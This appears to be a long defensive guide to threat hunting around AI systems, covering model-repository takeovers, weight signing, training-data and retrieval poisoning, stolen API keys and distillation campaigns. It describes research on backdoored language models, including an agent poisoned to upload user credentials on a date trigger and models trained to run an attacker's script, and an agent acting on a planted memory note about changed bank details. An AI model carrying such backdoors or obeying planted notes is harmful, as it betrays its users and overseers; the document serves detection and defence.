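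When an attacker takes over a model's old name, the trace depends on what happened to the original model. If the owner deleted it, requests return a 404 error until the attacker recreates it, so a hunter can search for model names that failed for a while and then worked again. If the owner transferred the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests with a 307 response and users notice nothing. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the old address serves the attacker's file. A hunter should list every model currently reached through a redirect and check whether the old account still exists.

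After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for orphaned models and blocking their deployment. That protects Vertex AI's users but not a company whose own scripts fetch models by name. Such a company can have its scripts request an exact revision by its hash. A recreated repository with different files wouldn't contain that revision, so the download would fail.

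### Changes inside a repository

In a company's own repository, unexplained new weights deserve more attention than a new committer. If the build system records a hash for each file its training and conversion jobs produce, the hunter can compare the hashes of the weight files with those records. A file that matches none of them was produced elsewhere. However, an intruder who controls the build system can create a matching job.

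Format changes are common because teams convert models to make them smaller or faster. A change from safetensors to pickle is more suspicious than the reverse because it adds the ability to run code, and few teams have a reason to do that. Unusual packaging also merits inspection. The lqc_model file used an old TAR-based format that PyTorch can still load, and Ali and Case believe this was the first use of that format in a real attack.

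Weak signs become useful when they occur together. For example, an account that first appeared on Monday might replace a production model on Tuesday night with a file in pickle format, with no record of a build job that produced it. Each event has an innocent explanation, but someone at the company should be able to give a single explanation for all of them.

### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of its contents and signs the hash with a private key. As *Sentry* (2025) describes, the user recomputes the hash from the downloaded copy and checks it against the signature. If even one weight has changed, the check fails. A successful check shows that the holder of the key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the model is safe, because a malicious publisher can sign too, and so can an intruder who takes over the publisher's build system.

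A signature also covers only the files that the publisher signed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign the weights but leave out templates and configuration files. If an intruder altered a prompt template stored in a separate file, the signature on the weights would still be valid. Signing every file in the release and checking them all before use would expose the change.

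Legitimate changes also cause failed checks. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each transformation of a model requires a new hash and signature. The most common transformation for models that people run on their own computers is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The provider signs the original weights, but a third party usually makes the quantised copy. The third party can sign that copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that this signature proves only where the copy came from. To show that the copy is a faithful conversion, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

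Liu and Tsai checked whether outsiders could reproduce the published files in 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories. None of the repositories recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. Four disclosed their other inputs, but Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tried from the published information alone. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the missing details of how each part was quantised, seven of eight files matched exactly. If a hunter converts a model and its hash differs from the public copy's, the cause may therefore be a compiler setting rather than an attack.

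An attacker can exploit a check that accepts two nearly identical copies as a match. In Liu and Tsai's tests, small changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could fall within the variation between honest builds, and their statistical test failed to detect a targeted change.

A file can also pass an integrity check when it comes from the wrong source or is out of date. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, keeps a public log of who signed each file. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), the log doesn't record which repository distributed the file, and the same file uploaded to two repositories has identical signatures. Some teams use a simpler check called an HMAC, a code computed with a secret that the producer and the user share. *Modelstamp* (2026) shows that anyone with the secret can produce a valid code for a replacement file, and that an attacker can present an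 old file with its old, still valid code. A team could therefore reinstall a model it had withdrawn because of a backdoor, and no check would fail. As well as checking the HMAC, the hunter should compare the version in use with the latest approved version.

### Unusual downloads

A thief with valid credentials downloads the same files as legitimate users, so the hunter needs a baseline of who reads which model, from where, and how much. Suppose a company keeps a 1 TB model as 200 files of 5 GB. Its inference servers read all 200 files after a release or a restart. An evaluation job reads one new version each night. Researchers mostly read small models, from the company's own cluster. A researcher's account that read all 200 files from an unfamiliar address would depart from the baseline in model, location and volume. An inference server that fetched a version retired last year would also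 stand out.

Daily totals alone can miss a thief who downloads a 200-file model at one file a day. Counting how many different files of a model each identity has read over a long period works better. A researcher who works with three of the files stays at three however often she reads them, while the thief's count keeps rising. Companies need to keep logs for the whole period, and many will first have to turn on Amazon's storage read records, which are off by default.

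Large downloads also have ordinary explanations. A new cluster has to fetch every file, and so does a server after someone deletes its local copy. The hunter can check whether the machine then loaded the model. A full download to a machine without the hardware to run it is harder to explain.

If the intruder controls an inference server, the repository's log may show nothing unusual, because the server is supposed to hold the weights. The evidence is then in the server's outbound traffic. A server that sends 100,000 answers of 4 kB each per day sends about 0.4 GB. An intruder copying weights from it at 1 MB/s would add 86 GB a day. Checking traffic volume this way doesn't find someone who trains a copy on the model's answers, since the weights never leave the server.

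A 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, recommended that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems with restricted access. This reduces the number of places to attack. It also makes the baseline more useful, because the list of permitted readers is short enough for a hunter to review by hand.

### Limits on outbound traffic

A large model's size helps the defender because it makes the model slower to copy. A thief can copy out a one-terabyte model in about 2.8 hours at 100 MB/s, but needs about 11.6 days at 1 MB/s. A cap on outbound traffic can therefore give the team days instead of hours to notice the theft, though it doesn't stop it.

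In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stricter security for its most capable models, it said it had begun to restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. The restrictions were meant to let its systems detect and block unusual traffic before someone could finish copying the weights. Anthropic described these controls as preliminary.

A cap has to apply to the total data leaving the protected environment. If each of 100 servers may send 1 MB/s, a thief who controls all of them can again take the model in 2.8 hours. The thief can also shrink the model first, at some loss of quality. Quantising 16-bit weights to 4 bits leaves about 250 GB, which takes 2.9 days at 1 MB/s. A cap protects small models much less. One with 7 billion 16-bit weights is 14 GB and takes under four hours at the same rate.

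The extra time helps only if somebody checks during the transfer. A weekly review would happen at least once during an 11.6-day transfer but could miss the 2.9-day transfer entirely. Teams that hunt a few times a year would need an automatic alert on the total volume sent over several days.

A 1 MB/s cap would make legitimate transfers of weights impractical, such as those to a cloud provider that hosts the model for customers. A company therefore has to exempt some destinations, and an intruder who can send data through an exempt route avoids the delay. Hunters should match each large transfer on those routes to a planned deployment and check who last changed the list of exemptions.

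## How can a harmful change to a training dataset be told from a routine one?

An approved version of a model shouldn't change, but a training dataset changes all the time, so a change in the dataset's hash is only weak evidence of an attack. In data poisoning, an attacker alters data so that a model trained on them learns something the attacker wants. Suppose a company trains an email filter on messages that people have labelled "phishing" or "safe". An attacker who changes 300 labels from "phishing" to "safe" can teach the filter to let similar messages through, but an annotator correcting 300 mistakes makes the same kind of edit.

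According to MITRE, intruders can also leave poisoned data behind to keep their access after restarts and changed credentials. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) says attackers already poison training data but names no victims, so a hunter has little idea how often to expect poisoning.

A threat hunter needs to examine both the provenance of a change and its content. Provenance is the history of the change, including who altered which records, through which process and with whose approval. Content evidence shows how the new data differ from the previous version. A hunter who checks only the content can miss ordinary-looking records that an intruder added through an unapproved route. Provenance alone may not reveal harmful records if an annotator with a valid account added them through an approved route.

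### Checking where a change came from

The first check uses a manifest, a list of every record in the dataset with its hash, its source, the account that added it and the approval for the change. The hunter recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. If a record's hash isn't on the list, the record was added or changed outside the normal process. If a hash on the list has no matching record, someone edited or deleted the original. The comparison doesn't help if the intruder can also rewrite the manifest, so the manifest has to be stored where people who edit the data can't alter it.

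The main official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends keeping an append-only ledger of changes, with each revision signed by the person who made it. It also recommends verifying the database at the start of every training run and, if the check fails, aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

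Hashes also help against split-view poisoning, in which an attacker takes over expired domains on a dataset's list of web addresses. The NSA estimates that controlling enough of a dataset to poison it would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a collection of captioned images. If the publisher lists a hash for each item, the downloader can discard anything that has changed. Many of the discarded items will be harmless, such as a resized photograph, but hundreds of changed items on one recently sold domain are worth investigating.

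The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that a hash can't reveal poison that was already in the data when the publisher computed the hash. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot, and the bad text stays in the published copy even if editors remove it from the site an hour later. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A hunter can look for edits made shortly before a snapshot and reversed soon afterwards. Data crawled from the open web are harder to check because there is no trusted original to compare them with.

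In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven partners, including the NSA, revised their guidance on AI supply chains, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The additions include advice to quarantine and test outside data before using them internally. The quarantined copy also helps in a hunt, because it shows what the data looked like when they arrived. The revised guidance still refers readers to the 2025 document for data security.

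### Comparing two versions

Next, the hunter lists every record added, deleted or edited since the last approved version, and groups the changes by account, source and time. In the email example, the hunter might find 1,000 new messages and 300 changed labels. If one contractor changed all 300 labels from "phishing" to "safe", the hunter should ask why, since honest corrections would normally go in both directions.

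Counting labels by source can reveal the same problem without examining each record. These figures are invented.

| Source | Messages before | Share phishing before | Messages after | Share phishing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | 60,000 | 20% | 60,600 | 20% |
| Purchased feed | 38,000 | 20% | 38,400 | 20% |
| Contractor | 2,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 5% |
| Whole dataset | 100,000 | 20% | 101,000 | 19.7% |

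The total barely changes, while the contractor's share falls by three-quarters. There may be an innocent reason, such as new labelling instructions, but the contractor's manager should be able to produce those instructions.

The hunter then looks for near-duplicates, because an attacker often needs several records that teach the same thing. A common method converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups texts whose embeddings are close together. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) explains that documents planted to influence the same query often share phrasing or a template, so they form tight clusters. Press releases and standard contracts also form clusters, but a cluster is more suspicious if all its members arrived together from a source that had never supplied such text.

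The last check measures distribution shift, a change in the overall make-up of the data. One simple measure is the total variation distance:

D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of records in category i before the change and qᵢ is the share afterwards. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the versions have no category in common. For the whole email dataset, D = ½ × (|0.200 − 0.197| + |0.800 − 0.803|) = 0.003. For the contractor's records alone, D = ½ × (|0.20 − 0.05| + |0.80 − 0.95|) = 0.15. The categories could also be languages, topics or length ranges.

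Small batches can vary widely by chance. If 20% of a source's messages are normally phishing, the share in a batch of 20 new messages would typically vary by about 9 percentage points either way. A 15-point change in a batch that small means little, but in a batch of 2,000 it would be far outside the usual variation.

The NSA suggests using the speed of a change to separate poisoning from natural drift, since slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable way to decide what to look at first, but it can mislead. The NSA's examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which is abrupt and harmless, and a small amount of poison may cause no visible change.

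### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) clarified how small that amount can be. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each combination three times.

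Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase above 50 as a success. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

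The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

Anthropic describes the study's backdoors as simple and designed to trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

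### Why totals can miss a poisoned dataset

A measure of the whole dataset may be useless, as the study's percentages show. Suppose a share ε of the new version is poisoned and the rest has the same make-up as before. If r is the make-up of the poisoned part, then q = (1 − ε)p + εr, so D is ε times the distance between p and r. That distance is at most 1, so D can't exceed ε, however strange the poisoned documents are. For the 13-billion-parameter model, ε was 0.0000016 when measured in tokens. The overall shift in the email example was nearly 2,000 times as large, and even that was easy to overlook.

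Checking documents one by one creates a different problem, because even an accurate filter can raise many false alarms. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones on average, that model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents but wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would raise about 1.5 million false alarms.

Provenance can help because it divides the data into smaller groups. If the 250 poisoned documents make up one account's unapproved upload, an analyst could read a sample of it in an afternoon, and every document in the sample would be poisoned. This works best for data that a company collects or commissions itself. An attacker who posts 250 pages on unrelated websites and waits for a crawler to collect them leaves no such group, since each page arrives through the normal process.

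### Later experiments

Later work supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but not that 250 is enough for every backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 experiments in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They tried to teach an agent to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples.

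*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a threshold of about 500 poisoned examples for a backdoor that made a model answer "Michael" in German. This threshold applied at a batch size of 128 and seemed to depend on it. Adding clean data weakened the backdoor when there were 500 poisoned examples, but with 1,500 it still worked after the researchers raised the clean data to 400,000 examples.

These results cast doubt on the NSA's advice to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples with clean data so that the model "forgets" them. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Clean data can even help the attacker hide the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often misbehaved without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

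There is less evidence on more harmful backdoors planted in pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to download and run an attacker's script, and the backdoor survived later training on clean data. When poison made up 0.1% of the data and the trigger was a file path containing "anthropic", the largest model ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With only 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 1.4%, from a single training run. So the number of documents needed may depend heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

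The effect of model size may also vary between attacks. Hu and colleagues' backdoor was stronger in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for poison that made models favour one answer over another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

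### What content checks can find

Poisoned text can look routine. Some of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents read like ordinary notes about software changes, and the researchers varied the documents' topics and styles, which would make them hard to find as near-duplicates. But the documents all pointed to the same script, so a hunter could search for a web address or command that suddenly appears in many otherwise unrelated documents. Testing the finished model on ordinary tasks wouldn't have revealed the poisoning, because the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one.

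Automatic filters vary widely in how well they detect poisoned examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three text anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, because the poison resembled normal training data. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combine formats such as images and text, averaged 98.4% recall with a false positive rate of 5.4% in its developers' own test on 19 poisoned datasets. The other filters in that test averaged between 7.4% and 46.9% recall.

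Harmful changes are easier to identify once a hunter has confirmed a few cases. *SAGE* (2026) searches for images similar to known poisoned ones. For three attacks on a standard image dataset with 500 poisoned examples, it found most of the poisoned examples from two confirmed cases, but it also removed about 200 clean images. On a harder dataset, it found about half of the 250 images planted in one attack. A hunter who finds one bad record by checking provenance should therefore search for similar ones before closing the case.

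### Retrieval indexes and agent memory

Some data, such as retrieval indexes and agent memory, affect a model without training. A retrieval index is a searchable collection of documents from which a program selects passages for the model's prompt. Agent memory consists of notes that an agent saves in one session and reads in another. Both may change daily, and a harmful entry can take effect the next time the model reads it.

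A large index offers little protection against planted passages. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that they reached the top ten results for 86.4% of queries in an index of 100,000 passages and for 74.2% in an index of 21 million. The number of planted passages per question may matter more. In a test on 100 questions, *TRIS* (2026) reports that one planted document never changed the answer, two changed it 47% of the time, and five changed it 66% of the time. A filter reduced the success rate with five documents to 8%. Hunters can therefore search recent additions for small groups of documents that give the same unusual answer to the same question.

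How well a detector identifies poisoned documents can depend on how the retrieval system is set up. The method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) found 88% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 13% of harmless ones when the system retrieved five documents per question. With ten documents and the same settings, it found 99% but wrongly flagged 58% of harmless ones.

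A baseline of writers and sources takes less effort and works well where few accounts should be writing, but badly where strangers are supposed to contribute. The table contains judgements about what a team can expect to baseline.

| Change | What can be baselined | What cannot |
|---|---|---|
| A nightly job copies the company wiki into the index | The job's account, its schedule, and whether each passage matches a wiki page | Whether what employees write is true |
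| An administrator uploads documents by hand | The few permitted accounts and the usual volume | The subject of an urgent upload |
| An intake job adds customer tickets or web pages | The job's account and daily volume | The authors, who are often new, and what they write |
| An agent saves a note to memory | The number of notes per session, and the kinds of material it had read beforehand | The content, since recording new facts is the purpose |

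For the wiki, the best sign is a passage in the index with no matching page, because it suggests that someone wrote to the index directly. MITRE lists vector databases, which store the embeddings for many indexes, among the systems intruders may move to after breaking in elsewhere. If the passage matches a page, the hunter has to check that page's edit history.

A hunter can learn very little from which account wrote a note to an agent's memory, because it is always the agent's own. Each note therefore needs the session's identifier and a record of what the agent had just read. Suppose a purchasing agent saves the note "Northgate's bank details have changed". If an authorised employee gave it that information, the note may be routine. If the agent had just opened an email from outside the company, the team should check with Northgate by phone and find every later session in which the agent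 read the note. Deleting the note prevents future harm, but the team will need to deal separately with any payment the agent has already made.

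## Which patterns of API use point to stolen keys, copied models or abuse?

An attacker can misuse a model through its inference API without altering a file or a dataset, by sending the kind of request the API is meant to answer. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) notes that each call made with stolen access looks legitimate in isolation, and that only the pattern, speed and context of the calls reveal the theft. A hunter therefore has to compare many requests. The requests available for comparison depend on whether the hunter works for the API's customer or its provider.

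### What the customer and the provider can see

A customer can see its own keys and bills, and whichever logs it has turned on. It knows its plans, so it can tell whether a tenfold rise in calls came from a product launch. The provider doesn't know those plans, but it can compare all its accounts, including their payment methods and network addresses. If a thief uses keys stolen from 50 companies through one server, each company sees one unfamiliar address, while the provider can see that 50 unrelated customers share it.

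Thieves pool stolen keys behind proxy servers. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found more than a dozen such proxies using stolen credentials for services including OpenAI, AWS and Azure. No single provider can see all the traffic through such a proxy.

Billing data can arrive too late to help the customer. A post on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), describes a bill of about $14,000 at a Brazilian family's tyre shop, where the billing data took ten hours to appear. According to the post, the stolen key was a Google Maps key that had gained access to Google's Gemini models without any warning. A list of only the keys created for AI would have left it out.

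Sometimes the provider acts before the customer does. Another forum post, *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, describes a prototype that had been idle since November 2025. On 28 April 2026 somebody ran up about $6,000 in charges on its key in roughly 40 minutes, and Google's automated systems suspended the project shortly afterwards. Both posts are victims' own accounts, written while they were disputing the charges.

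Customers can monitor their API use better by sending all model requests through a logging proxy, as Red Canary's *Threats to AI infrastructure* recommends. A thief who uses a stolen key to call the provider directly won't appear in the proxy's log, but a hunter can detect those calls by comparing it with the provider's log. If the proxy recorded 40,000 calls on Tuesday and the provider's log shows 52,000, then 12,000 calls bypassed the proxy. They may come from a developer's test script rather than a thief, but the team would want to know about either.

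### The usual order of signs after a key is stolen

Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024 for the theft of model access, usually with stolen credentials. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who took cloud credentials from a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a web framework. They had a script that could check credentials against ten AI services.

The first sign was a request that tested whether the key had access to a Claude model on Bedrock. The attackers set the maximum answer length to −1 tokens, which is invalid, so the request returned an error and the model generated nothing. A "ValidationException" meant that the key had access to the model, while "AccessDenied" would have meant that it didn't. Hunters can search CloudTrail for validation errors from identities that have never called a model before. A programming mistake can cause the same error, but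 it usually comes from an application that also makes successful calls.

Next, the attackers checked whether Bedrock was recording prompts, which it doesn't do by default. They appear to have used OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that lets many people share a pool of keys without seeing them. Its developers say it won't use an AWS key with prompt logging enabled. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that by September 2024 some attackers were deleting the logging configuration. CloudTrail still recorded that deletion and the later model calls, but not the prompts.

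These checks also bias what researchers know about the thieves. Sysdig found that about 95% of the prompts it captured were for role play, but it could only read prompts from thieves who had not avoided or disabled logging. More careful thieves may use stolen access for other purposes.

The third sign is use from a new place or with new software. The attackers Brucato described called models in several regions, and their requests carried the proxy's user agent, the text a program uses to identify itself. Attackers also change which functions they call. Sysdig saw attackers using Converse, a new way to query models on Amazon Bedrock, within 30 days of its introduction. CloudTrail records those calls as "Converse", not "InvokeModel", so a hunter who searched only for the older name would miss them.

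A jump in request volume tends to be the last sign to appear. Sysdig watched attackers send a few hundred requests a day for months, then 61,000 within three hours on 11 July 2024.

CrowdStrike's account of a theft in May 2026 follows much the same order, with an extra step in the middle. The intruder had a long-term access key, which doesn't expire automatically. He looked up which account it belonged to and tested its permissions with "dry run" requests, which check whether an action would succeed without performing it. He then tried to call a model and failed, partly because nobody had submitted the form the cloud provider requires before granting access. So he created a temporary session with administrator permissions, named it "console-session" to make it look like an ordinary login, and submitted the form himself. He then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's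 limits slowed him.

CrowdStrike doesn't mention a check of the logging settings in that case, and in the forum post about the idle prototype, the billing record showed nothing before the spike. Hunters can therefore use the order as a guide to where to look, but a missing step doesn't rule out theft.

Some of these early steps are good triggers for alerts. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* detects an identity that lists the available models and then calls one with a long-term key. Elastic considers this unusual in production because most legitimate Bedrock workloads use roles with short-lived credentials. The rule runs every ten minutes and searches the previous 30 minutes of logs, so it would miss an intruder who listed the models on Monday and called one on Tuesday. A hunter searching a month of logs for the same two events could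 find that intruder.

### What stolen access costs

The most widely repeated figure, $46,000 a day, is a calculation and not a bill. Brucato assumed that a thief used Claude 2 at its limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, in four regions at once:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

Sysdig estimated that thieves using the more expensive Claude 3 Opus could run up costs of more than $100,000 a day. In practice, they may reach a limit or stop before costs get that high.

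The losses victims report are lower but still severe. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a small software business that normally spent $180 a month and was charged $82,314 in 48 hours. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, adds that the business consisted of three developers in Mexico and that the thief mainly used Gemini 3 Pro's image and text services. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker used an Australian consultant's key to make over 60,000 requests overnight, at an average of about 30 cents each, and went past a $1,400 spending cap.

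The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of the loss. A hunter should also look at tokens and prices, because an image or a long answer from an expensive model can cost far more than a short reply from a cheap one.

### Scanning for model servers and agent middleware

Some thieves don't need a stolen key because they find a server that requires no key. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, has no authentication by default. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet in more than 130 countries. Their owners aren't billed per request, so they don't have the bill that gives API customers the clearest sign of theft. Clark observed one intruder using an exposed server for about eight and a half hours and points out that the owner would see only an open port and a busier machine.

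The intruder's software requested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which Ollama can serve. A server owner who keeps request logs can look for similar intrusions by searching for the names of models the server has never hosted. An employee's badly configured program could send the same kind of request, but that request would normally come from inside the company's network.

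Most evidence about scanning comes from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions against decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Just two IP addresses produced 80,469 of those sessions (88%) in the eleven days from 28 December. Whoever used them tried more than 73 model endpoints, apparently looking for misconfigured proxies that would expose access to commercial models.

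The test prompts were deliberately trivial. The most common was "hi", and another asked how many states the United States has. An alert on either prompt would also flag people trying out a chatbot, so a hunter would do better to look for a single source that sends the same trivial prompt to many models in quick succession.

A second campaign tried to make servers contact an address the sender controlled, for example by telling Ollama to download a model from there. If a server makes the connection, the sender knows that their input can control its outbound traffic. GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug-bounty hunters were probably responsible, because they commonly use this technique and the callback service involved. In *Threat Actors Are Already Scanning For Your AI Deployments and Middleware*, Zenity Labs considers hostile actors more likely. Neither company has identified the senders,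 but whoever they were, the owner of a server that made the connection has the same weakness to fix.

Zenity Labs argues that the scanners were likely targeting companies' own middleware rather than OpenAI or Anthropic themselves. This middleware includes gateways, programs that imitate OpenAI's API, and the servers behind agents. It often holds valid credentials for a commercial model and may also connect to internal tools and data, so an intruder could gain more from it than from a bare model server.

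For agents, Zenity Labs suggests extracting every web address from the logs, removing the expected domains, and recording how often each remaining domain occurs and when it first appeared. The hunter then traces the unfamiliar domains to the sessions that produced them. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, callback addresses are more likely to appear in the arguments of a tool call than in the user's prompt. A known callback domain in a prompt shows only that somebody made an attempt, which worked if a request to that domain was completed.

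Tracing the scanner is harder because Amazon's AgentCore doesn't automatically log the IP address of the person using an agent, and Azure's Application Insights records it as 0.0.0.0 unless developers change the setup. A company has to capture its visitors' addresses in its own front end before it can compare them with the ones GreyNoise has published.

Attackers also scan for MCP servers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 on decoys run by Pillar Security, and describes a business that resold access to exposed endpoints. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* adds that by the end of January, 60% of the attack traffic was reconnaissance of MCP servers. Pillar attributes this reconnaissance to a separate actor. These figures measure attacks on decoys, so they don't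 show how many real companies suffered losses.

### Detecting a model copier from the spread of queries

Early research on detecting model extraction, which means training a copy on a model's answers, dealt with image classifiers. Juuti, Szyller, Marchal and Asokan published the best-known method, PRADA, in 2019.

PRADA examines how far apart a customer's queries are. When the model assigns a new image x to a class, the detector measures the distance from x to the nearest earlier image that it has kept for that customer and class:

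d(x) = min ‖x − y‖, taken over the kept images y

Juuti and colleagues assumed that these distances would roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary photographs. The extraction attacks of the time used many artificial images, which the attacker made by changing earlier images by small, regular amounts. Their distances bunch together and distort the curve. PRADA uses the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard test of whether a sample follows a bell curve, and raises an alarm when the result falls below a chosen threshold. In its developers' tests, it detected every extraction attack known at the time without a false positive.

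PRADA can miss an attack split across accounts because it keeps a separate history for each customer. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 photographs and makes one altered copy of each. If he sends everything from one account, the detector finds 1,000 suspiciously close pairs. If he sends the originals from one account and the copies from another, neither history contains any of these pairs, and each set looks about as varied as ordinary photographs. With hundreds of accounts, each history may also be too short for the test to detect anything.

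Pooling the queries of all customers would bring the pairs back together, but it would mix the attacker's queries with everyone else's, so the provider first has to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker.

Language models add a further difficulty because PRADA was designed for models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, whereas a chatbot writes free text. Many honest customers also insert different names or figures into the same prompt template thousands of times, so very similar queries are normal.

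### The distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

Distillation is training a model on another model's outputs. Developers often do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing it with Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic claims that they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The table lists its claims about each company.

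| Company accused | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's public product plans |

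The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a single developer could easily make in a month. Anthropic says the traffic came through commercial proxy services that replace each banned account with a new one. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A per-account volume limit would have done little to stop this traffic.

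Anthropic therefore looked for similarities between accounts. In its example, a prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is unremarkable, but Anthropic saw tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Some of DeepSeek's alleged prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer, which is more useful as training data than to somebody who only wants the answer.

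The accounts also switched models together. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers try a new model on its first day, so a quick switch is weak evidence on its own. The evidence is stronger if accounts that claim to be unrelated switch at the same moment and continue with the same prompts.

All of these claims come from Anthropic. It published no logs or account lists that outsiders could use to check the figures, and no estimate of how many honest accounts its detectors flag. It competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. Shared payment methods can help show that certain accounts were working together, but it is harder to establish who directed them because that depends on metadata only Anthropic has seen.

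Google and OpenAI made related claims the same month. Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time. In a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China, OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. The three companies describe the same general method, but each is describing attacks on its own product.

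### GTG-1002 and misuse by account holders

A user can also misuse a model through their own account, without a stolen key or a disputed bill. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations, and that a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

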